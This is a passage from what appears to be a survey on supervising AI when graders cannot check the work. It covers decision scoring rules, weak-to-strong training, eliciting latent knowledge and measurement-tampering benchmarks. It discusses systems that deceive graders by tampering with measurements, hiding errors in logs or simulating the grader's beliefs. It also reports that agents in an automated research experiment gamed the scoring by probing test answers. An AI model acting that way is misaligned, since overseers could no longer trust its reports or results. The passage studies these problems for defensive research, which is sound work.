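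Randomising works only if the score is weighted correctly. Chen and Kash consider a rule that takes each of two options with a probability proportional to its forecast, along with a score that is strictly proper for a single adviser. If a market uses this score and its current forecasts are 80 and 70 per cent, a trader who agrees with both does best by changing them to 75 and 75, which gives the principal no information. This happens because the score weights each forecast by the probabilities that this forecast would have produced, but the principal acts on the final one.

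With the correct weights, a trader has the same expected payoff as in separate markets for every option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends this result to markets that trade securities, and *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the method to AI agents. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner receives some information about each case, picks one action and sees only that action's result. In the 2022 paper, the agents report predictions, the principal draws an action at random, and each agent receives a score weighted as in the markets.

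### What randomising costs

The principal must sometimes take an option that looks worse. Doing so less often raises the success rate but makes the adviser's score more erratic. The table shows this for an honest adviser in the two-option example, where the adviser's expected loss is 0.2875 in every row.

| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Standard deviation of the loss | Largest possible loss |
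|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.63 | 9 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 2.0 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 900 |

In the third row, an honest adviser loses about 90 points if the principal takes B and it succeeds, which happens once in 2,000 decisions. An adviser who cares only about the average score will accept this risk, but a risk-averse one may not. The scores also take a long time to become informative. In 100 decisions, the principal has a 37 per cent chance of never taking B and so learning nothing about the forecasts for it.

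In a market, the principal bears some of this risk. Chen and colleagues prove that if the probability of some option can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the principal might have to pay. They therefore suggest making the preferred option as likely as the principal's budget allows.

Some principals can randomise with little harm, such as a website that shows a few visitors a less promising page. But if A and B were operations with survival rates of 60 and 5 per cent, giving one patient in ten operation B to keep the adviser honest would cause an average of 5.5 more deaths per 100 patients than always using A. Even a 1 per cent chance of receiving B would be hard to justify to the patient who received it.

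The promise to randomise may also be hard to believe. Once the forecasts are in, the principal has every reason to take A, so Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible". The principal doesn't have to announce exact probabilities beforehand. Advisers only need to believe that every option has a chance of being chosen and that the scoring weights will match the probabilities used. An adviser who doubts this has no reason to forecast carefully about B.

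*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomising by asking for forecasts of a proxy that the principal will observe whichever action they choose. For example, if a scan that every patient will have indicates which operation is better, a hospital might ask advisers to predict the scan's result. The hospital can then score every forecast and still choose the better operation every time. The method works only as well as the proxy predicts the outcome that matters.

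### Paying the adviser by results

The other main remedy is to give the adviser a stake in the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal who always follows the adviser's recommendation, then pays the adviser based on the adviser's prediction and the outcome. The simplest scheme pays the adviser a fixed share of the principal's utility. If success is worth 1 and the adviser receives a tenth of it, the adviser earns 0.06 on average by recommending A and 0.005 by recommending B.

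The principal may also want to know how likely A is to succeed. One score that achieves this, which Chen and Kash credit to Othman and Sandholm, amounts to a point for success minus the squared error. Because $y$ is 0 or 1, this equals

$$y - (p-y)^2 = 2py - p^2$$

An adviser who believes the chance of success is $q$ gets the highest average score, $q^2$, by reporting $p = q$. Honestly recommending A scores 0.36 on average, while honestly recommending B scores 0.0025. Recommending A but claiming a 90 per cent chance of success scores 0.27.

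We can also read this score as a sale of shares. An adviser who reports $p$ buys $2p$ shares in the project for a total of $p^2$, and each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The price rises with each share bought, reaching $p$ after $2p$ shares. The adviser stops buying when the price reaches a share's expected payoff, $q$, and so reports $p = q$. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, under every proper rule for this setting the adviser is given or buys shares in the principal's utility, at prices that do not depend on the recommended option.

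Their Theorem 3.1 shows that such a rule must give the same expected score to two predictions for the recommended option if they imply the same expected utility. (The theorem assumes that this utility lies strictly between the best and worst possible, and that the false prediction doesn't rule out anything that could happen.) A proper rule can therefore strictly reward honesty about which option is best and what its expected utility is. If the principal has private evidence, the rule can also reward an honest forecast of that evidence. It can't strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as the variance of the result or the probability of a particular outcome.

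When there are only two outcomes, the expected utility determines both probabilities, so no information is lost. With three, the loss can be serious. Suppose full recovery is worth 1, partial recovery 0.6 and death 0, and the best operation leads to full recovery 60 per cent of the time and death 40 per cent. An adviser could instead predict full recovery in 3 per cent of cases, partial recovery in 95 and death in 2. Both predictions have an expected utility of 0.6, so a proper rule gives the adviser no reason to prefer the true one. The recommendation would still be correct, but the patient would be told that the risk of death is 2 per cent when it is 40.

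An extra reward for accuracy would bring back the original problem. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best option leads to any of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, while another option always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, an honest prediction earns $1/m$ for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one.

Chen and colleagues find that a principal can get an honest recommendation exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the principal's preferences. This condition covers anyone who maximises expected utility but excludes a principal who would rather toss a coin than commit to either option, perhaps because a lottery seems fairer.

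Paying by results also requires the principal to measure the result. If the software installer's user pays for a working installation but sees only the log, the adviser's shares pay out whenever the log shows success, and hiding errors becomes profitable again. The adviser must have no other stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues mention work by Craig Boutilier on compensating advisers who have such a stake, although in his model the predicted event doesn't depend on the principal's choice.

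### More than one adviser

Adding advisers does not remove the limits on paying by results. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that these limits still apply to any adviser whose evidence could, as far as the others know, change the choice in any direction. In particular, nobody may profit when the project fails, because anyone who did would want the principal to choose badly. This rules out short-selling, so a critic with good evidence that a plan will fail cannot earn money by betting against it.

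The principal also cannot reward advisers for how much they change the decision. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility must receive the same expected score, even if one overturns the decision and the other leaves it unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest instead rewarding advisers for how valuable their information is expected to be before anyone knows what it is.

The limits are looser for an adviser who cannot affect the choice. In one of their examples, the principal always follows the first adviser when that adviser knows the best option for certain. The second adviser can't influence the decision in those cases, so the principal can safely pay them for an accurate prediction.

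Advisers' uncertainty about one another's reports can also replace deliberate randomising. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), advisers report without seeing one another's reports. The reports determine the principal's choice with no random step, but no single adviser can know it in advance. Under certain conditions on the advisers' shared prior beliefs, this gives each of them a strict incentive to be honest.

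Hudson instead makes advisers compete in a zero-sum game. Suppose two advisers know the true probabilities in the two-option example. The principal takes the option with the highest forecast from either adviser, and each adviser's score is the other's squared error minus their own. If both are honest, both expect 0. If one calls A hopeless, the principal still takes A on the other's forecast, and the liar expects to lose 0.36. If both call A hopeless, either can gain 0.36 by telling the truth. Steering the principal to a more predictable option no longer helps either adviser, because it reduces both advisers' errors equally. The actual outcome determines who did better, so the advisers don't have to persuade a judge, as they would in a debate.

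The argument in this example depends on both advisers having the same information. Suppose B's true chance of success is 0.55, but the second adviser thinks it is 0.3, and both know A's is 0.6. If both report honestly, the principal takes A and neither gains. But if the first adviser claims 0.61 for B, the principal takes B. The first adviser loses 0.0036 for exaggerating and the second loses 0.0625 for being mistaken, so the first gains about 0.06 by steering the principal to the worse option.

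## Training a stronger model on a weaker grader's labels

When a task is too hard for the people checking it, developers may have only those people's unreliable judgements to train on. *Weak-to-strong training* means training a more capable model on labels or scores from a less capable one. It leaves the grader's mistakes in the data and relies on the stronger model to learn the task despite them, whereas debate tries to help the grader reach better verdicts. It addresses an ability gap, because the stronger model must be able to judge the material better than the grader can.

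### A small model in place of the human grader

Human labels are slow to collect, and for work that is beyond people there may be no answer key to check them against. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided both problems by using a small language model in place of the person:

1. They *fine-tuned* a small pretrained model, which means training it further on one task, using half of the data and its true answers. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the other half, mistakes included.
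2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect labels.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) shows how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

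If the supervisor answers 60 per cent of test questions correctly, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, PGR is 15/30, or one half. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. The ratio becomes erratic when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor gets 70.0 per cent and the ceiling 70.1, a student that gets 71 has a PGR of 10.

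### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Results differed greatly across three kinds of task.

The first was a set of 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. Students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

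In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, PGR was lower for larger students. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, whose pretraining data included chess games. PGR doesn't measure this, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling.

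Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to ordinary grading. The models had to predict which of several ChatGPT replies a human rater preferred, and students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its usual form would probably scale poorly to models that exceed human ability.

A different adjustment helped each task. In chess, they used a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling puzzles for the next. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the replies without saying which ones people preferred, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. For the language tasks, they added an *auxiliary confidence loss*. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label. With the extra loss, it pulls the prediction towards

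$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat{f}$$

where $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes" and $\hat{f}$ is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives 0.4, the student leans towards "yes" and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The target is then $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$, so training strengthens the student's disagreement instead of correcting it. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero, which let the labels guide the student before its own opinion counted for much.

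With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It slightly reduced the performance of smaller students. It also strengthens confident mistakes as readily as well-founded disagreements, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

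A student that learned to reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0. The students did better partly because pretraining had already taught them much of what they needed. Imperfect labels may be enough for such a model to identify which of the concepts it already recognises are relevant to the task.

Burns and colleagues found some support for this inside the student: fine-tuning on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from its activations. Before fine-tuning, linear classifiers fitted to the activations using true answers had an average accuracy of 72 per cent on a subset of the language tasks. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82 per cent when it was fine-tuned on true answers.

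The type of mistake also matters, as it does with automatic verifiers. A supervisor with 75 per cent accuracy might mislabel a random quarter of the questions. The correct rule then still fits the labels best, and with enough examples the student approaches the ceiling. But the supervisor might instead mislabel every question containing a double negative, where these make up a quarter of the data. A student that learns the best-fitting rule then has a PGR of 0.

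Burns and colleagues tested two extremes of supervisor error with linear classifiers. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could copy its judgements exactly and hardly improved on it. When they instead flipped enough true labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

The mistakes of real small models fell in between. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had copied some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels.

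Stopping early can help too, because a student may learn the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak added about 5 points of PGR. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. But finding the peak required true answers, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training too long on weak labels, based on theory. Its bounds on the student's error depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is.

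### What the theories assume

Three papers from 2026 prove that a student can learn well from a flawed supervisor, each in a simplified setting.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a task where the right answer depends on a single direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction learns nothing useful, even from true labels. They model pretraining as a step that points the student roughly the right way. If $r$ is the student's distance from the true direction, training on weak labels then pulls it towards the truth with a strength of at least

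$$\mu r^2 - \varphi r$$

where $\mu$ describes how strongly true labels would pull and $\varphi$ limits how much the supervisor's bias distorts that pull. This is positive only while $r$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$. The guarantee therefore runs out at a distance that depends on the supervisor's bias, and more training need not bring the student any closer.

The need for pretraining comes partly from their choice of task, a type that a model can't learn from a random start. Their other evidence comes from hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later checkpoints beat their supervisors.

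*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student reward model that adds up scores for several tasks. Pretraining has narrowed down where each task's relevant feature lies but hasn't found it. If the full space has 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the search to 100, the student needs on the order of $100^{3/2} = 1{,}000$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without this narrowing, it would need at least about 10,000. Under further conditions, the student also keeps its features for other tasks, which ordinary fine-tuning can destroy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student finds the feature more precisely than the supervisor did. It also assumes a small network already divided into groups of neurons for different tasks, and the experiments use only synthetic data.

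A student does not always need pretraining to outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a linear student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and no early stopping. The student can still do better because it is trained on too few of the teacher's predictions to reproduce the teacher exactly.

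For example, suppose the true coefficients are 3 and 0, and the teacher has learned 3 and 1. If both inputs vary equally, the teacher's squared error is 1. A student that learns only the first coefficient has an error of 0, one that learns only the second has an error of 10, and one that learns both has the same error as the teacher. In the paper's model, the number of examples and the structure of the inputs determine how much signal and noise the student learns. With too few examples it misses the signal, and with too many it can learn the teacher's noise, although in some settings it outperforms the teacher with any number of examples below the number of coefficients. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

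### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A student may beat its supervisor on one dataset because it has learned patterns specific to that dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training reward models on one preference dataset and evaluating them on others without further training. It used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion, with models drawn from the Llama and Qwen families.

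The table gives some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy relative to the supervisor. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose a label. ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' own method.

| Student and method | Trained on | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain weak labels | Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | +0.52 (RAIL) |
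| Llama, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | +9.95 (Anthropic Helpful), +6.25 (UltraFeedback) |
| Qwen, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | −2.61 (Anthropic Helpful), +4.69 (UltraFeedback) |

ANCHOR penalises the student when its internal representation of a reply moves far from that of the original pretrained model. The penalty is meant to stop fine-tuning on weak labels from overwriting general features with ones that work only on the training dataset. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but a student trained this way can still do worse than its supervisor on another dataset (last row).

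PGR would have been a poor guide here. One Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of over 15 on its original dataset, because the supervisor and the ceiling were almost level there, which made a gain of a point or two look very large. On another dataset, its net score was −0.39 points, which is its gain over the supervisor there minus any loss on the original dataset.

The datasets also came from different annotators with different standards, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect disagreement about what makes a good reply rather than a failure to learn. Either cause creates much the same difficulty for a developer who wants one reward model to work everywhere.

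### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network, the *trust function*, to use a weak teacher's internal activations as it finishes an answer to predict whether that answer is correct. They trained it on a dataset with known answers, used it to score the teacher's answers to new questions, and fine-tuned the student on the highest-scoring ones.

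| Teacher and its accuracy | Student | No training | Unselected weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3% | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |

The first two rows are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks, and the last is for mathematics. On the multiple-choice questions, training on trusted labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels in five of eight model pairs, better results in one and worse in two. In mathematics, the student gained over 90 per cent of what true labels would have added, even though almost a third of the answers the filter kept were wrong.

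Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the student's accuracy before training as the baseline for recovery, which is a stricter test than PGR when the student starts out much more accurate than its teacher. In the first row, training on unselected labels recovered 12 per cent of the possible improvement. That student's PGR would be 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 without any training.

The method needs labelled examples similar to the questions it will be applied to. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on others, but did worse when the format changed, for example to chess puzzles. The method also uses the teacher's activations, which are not available when the teacher is a person. A version for human raters would need another way to tell when they are likely to be wrong.

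### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

With several supervisors available, the obvious choice is the most accurate one, but Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can be a mistake. Some of a supervisor's errors follow patterns that the student can represent and will learn, while the student filters out the rest. In the simplest case they consider,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{inherited} + \text{filtered}$$
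$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited}$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when the filtered error is larger than $A$.

In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1. The student's error is then $2 + 1 = 3$ if it filters out the larger part and $2 + 4 = 6$ if it filters out the smaller one. Similarly, in a panel of human raters, one who makes many erratic mistakes may be a better teacher than one who makes fewer but always favours confident-sounding answers.

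A developer can't tell from unlabelled data alone which supervisor to use. Li and Cai construct two situations in which two supervisors make identical predictions but the truth differs. In one, the developer should give the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight and the second 3/8, and in the other the reverse. The developer can't distinguish the situations from the predictions, but can with some true labels. The number of labels required depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, which is at most one less than the number of supervisors. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation.

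These results assume squared error and a linear student whose training settings don't depend on the labels. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the formulas don't directly apply to it. A developer can still use the main lesson by training a student on each supervisor's labels and comparing the students on a small set of trusted answers.

### Agents that search for better methods

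In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student had 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict preferences between chat replies. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *automated alignment researchers*, reports that two researchers spent seven days on four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

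One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. It then trains a student on the combined labels, uses the student to improve the estimates, and repeats the process. Other methods give more weight to examples where an unsupervised reading of the student's activations agrees with the label.

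0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how well the method would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept the best. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which worked, without using the supervisor or the student.

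On other data, the best method worked for both mathematics and coding, while a second worked for mathematics but not for coding. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, using the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78, accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough, so the method might still work at that scale.

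### From small models to human graders

Human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people think, and Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic. Human mistakes are also often systematic. In the experiment on misleading arguments, readers who had three minutes to check an answer approved many wrong answers because the arguments for them were convincing. A student model can recognise convincing arguments, so it can learn to reward them. The next section discusses a theorem about grader errors that a system can learn.

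Large models may also do well in these experiments because they have read human-level answers to similar questions, so superhuman answers might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models pretrained without labels. A supervisor with 56.6 per cent accuracy produced a student with 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent, which is a PGR of 0.42. This suggests that a student doesn't need to have seen the answers before, though classifying photographs is very different from judging work that no person understands.

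In the reward-modelling task, the ground-truth answers were human preferences, so a PGR of 1 would have meant matching the human raters even where they were wrong. The experiment shows how well a large model recovers human judgement from a small model's imitation of it, but doesn't test whether the large model can improve on that judgement.

When people can't judge the work, there may be no true labels for calculating a ceiling, choosing when to stop training or deciding between methods. Developers could train only on easy cases that people label reliably and hope that the student extends what it learns to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, training on easy puzzles improved average performance, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than without fine-tuning.

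They also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences on a fixed set of replies. They did not test whether a policy trained against those models would exploit their errors.

A grader that lacks facts poses a different problem from one that lacks ability. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor and the student read the same material. Suppose instead that the software installer's rater sees only the log, while the student sees the whole run. If the rater treats every empty log as a success, it will mislabel every hidden failure. The student can easily detect the characters that discard the error messages in those runs, so it may learn to reward them. If hidden failures are rare in the labelled runs, the student might instead apply what it learned from visible failures, much as Lang and Forré hope their probe would. A student that also sees only the log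 can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation, however capable it is. Even the ceiling model would have no true labels for how the surgeon's treated patients would have fared without treatment.

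## Getting a system to report what the grader cannot check

A system that observed a whole run could report to the grader what is missing from the log. Training it to do so is difficult because the grader can only reward answers that look right. This problem is called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond, using many devices in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a camera feed and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Protecting the diamond produces such a video, but so does replacing the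 diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

To predict that a tampered camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on easy scenes, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in scenes where people can't be sure.

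Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* takes its answer from the predictor's model of the room. If that model records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers in every easy scene and differ only when the video would mislead people. If the people labelling the scenes make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake.

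More cameras would make people harder to fool, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case. They test each proposal by looking for a conceivable system, however unlikely, on which it would fail. The possibility that training produces the human simulator is therefore enough for them to reject this proposal, although they find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator.

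### True, honest and approved answers

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with the example of a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether programs are correct. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most likely. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the grader would consider most likely. The term generalizes "human simulator", since the grader need not be a person.

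| Program | Truthful answer | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an obvious flaw | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| Has a flaw that only the system finds | Flawed | Flawed | Sound |
| Has a flaw that neither finds | Flawed | Sound | Sound |
| Is sound, but the system wrongly suspects a flaw | Sound | Flawed | Sound |

In the last row, the simulator is right and the honest system is wrong, so a good record on questions people can check doesn't show that a system is honest. The engineer needs an honest system for the second row, where the system knows something the engineer doesn't.

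Under the definition of honesty, a system only has to give its best guess. A system that gives a program a 51 per cent chance of being sound is honest if it answers "sound", though the engineer might like to know how unsure it is. The scoring rules for advisers discussed earlier can elicit such probabilities, but they work by rewarding each forecast. A solution to ELK has to produce a system that still answers honestly after training, when no reward depends on the answer.

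### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues use a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, one is the system's decision and one is its reward. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe. In the code example, the program's correctness $Y$ is a fact about the world, $E$ is the engineer's best guess about it and $D$ is the system's decision, which is its answer. The reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. The reward can't depend directly on $Y$ when the engineer can't observe $Y$.

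One such diagram represents the real world, and another represents the system's internal model of it. The system's beliefs are the probabilities in its internal model. A change in conditions, such as a move from ordinary programs to ones with deliberately subtle flaws, alters some of the probabilities in the real diagram. A system is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible average reward under every such change.

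Theorem 4.1 concerns questions where what the system observes determines the answer. In suitable environments, once a system is capable enough, its honest answers to such questions are the same as the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They showed that a system that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of conditions must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. A perfectly accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1. If the system's probability is off by less than one half, it considers the true answer more likely than not, so its best guess is correct.

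This is a strict condition. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, a referee who repeats their call is honest but not truthful, and greater skill at interpreting their calls wouldn't help. The theorem doesn't cover the surgeon either, because the surgeon cannot tell from any observation how a treated patient would have fared without surgery. Where the theorem does apply, developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers, but only if the grader knows which answers are true.

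### What a grader's mistakes teach

Theorem 5.1 applies to graders who make *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the grader's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. With such a grader, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator, because matching the grader's verdict scores higher than answering honestly.

As with automatic verifiers and weak supervisors, random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose the system always recognises a certain kind of flaw. If the engineer misses that flaw at random 30 per cent of the time, the system still scores best by honestly answering "flawed", because that answer matches most of the engineer's verdicts. If the engineer instead misses it in every long program, a system that has learned this pattern scores higher by calling those programs sound. A more capable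 system may therefore have more incentive to be dishonest, because it can predict mistakes that look random to a weaker one.

Removing those mistakes from the training data isn't enough. Theorem 5.2 assumes that the grader is always right during training but would be wrong under some other conditions. If the training method doesn't favor any robustly capable system over another, it may still produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

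The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the grader's answer. While the grader makes no mistakes, both goals lead to the same best behaviour. Systems pursuing either goal therefore score equally well in training, and their scores can't be used to tell them apart. Perfect answers leave several goals possible, just as comparisons between logs left several return functions possible earlier.

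### What indifference assumes

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, which is a weaker result than the word "impossibility" in the paper's title could suggest. Training may still produce an honest system, and the theorem would hold even if only one training run in a thousand produced a simulator.

The theorem also depends heavily on its main premise, indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem could therefore stop applying if developers learned more about their training method, even if they didn't change it. The paper's abstract omits this premise when it rules out any guarantee from feedback that depends only on behaviour. The omission matters because a method could use only such feedback and still reliably favour one of two systems that behave identically in training.

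Real training does favour some solutions over others, a tendency known as *inductive bias*. The direct translator might be easier to learn because it reuses what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator also needs a model of how people reason. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating them might be harder than modelling human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of pushing training towards the translator and argued that none was sufficient in the worst case.

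*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that people who later use it can draw on what it knows about an ideal evaluator. Even a simulator could then be useful, if it simulated a good enough evaluator. But if the evaluators used in training all miss the same flaw, the model has to extrapolate to one who would catch it, and their feedback alone doesn't determine how it will do so.

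Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. For example, chemists once wrongly thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist asked how much phlogiston a log contains has no such quantity in mind. The chemist could simulate an eighteenth-century colleague's answer, but that would not be a report of what the chemist believes.

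The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal computations. The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training but compute them differently, so a developer who could read those computations might tell them apart.

### Looking for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a set of short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond, and code written for a "robber" and a "protector" changes it. Three measurements check whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description mentions one. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements indicate that it is safe, because a hard rock left in the vault passes the hardness check and the protector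 has altered the other two.

This is one of four datasets. Each has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A detector can learn from the measurements in both parts, but it never receives the truth for the untrusted part. Its score, called AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

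One of the more successful methods exploits failed tampering. If an agent tampers with only some of the measurements, the measurements disagree. A probe on the model's internal activations can learn to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, and may then also recognise tampering that succeeded. For example, the software installer might hide an error in the log but overlook a second check that tries to run a small CUDA program. If the log were the only measurement, the probe would have no disagreement to learn from.

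Several methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs and on a set of stories about AI systems with profit targets. For the vault programs, the paper is inconsistent about whether any method came close to a probe trained on the truth. None did according to the results section, but four did according to a summary table. No method beat the simplest baselines at the most realistic task, telling whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

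Roger and colleagues knew the truth because they had generated the programs and let GPT-4 decide what happened in the stories. They used this knowledge to measure success and to choose which methods to feature. A real grader might have the trusted cases, if some were simple enough to rule out tampering, but would not know the truth about the others. The grader could build the same detector but could not measure how well it worked. The examples were also fixed in advance, so no agent was learning to evade detection.

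Even so, the team's post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* calls this probably the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. If developers could reliably extract a system's knowledge of tampering, they could train it not to tamper.

### Models that are wrong on cue

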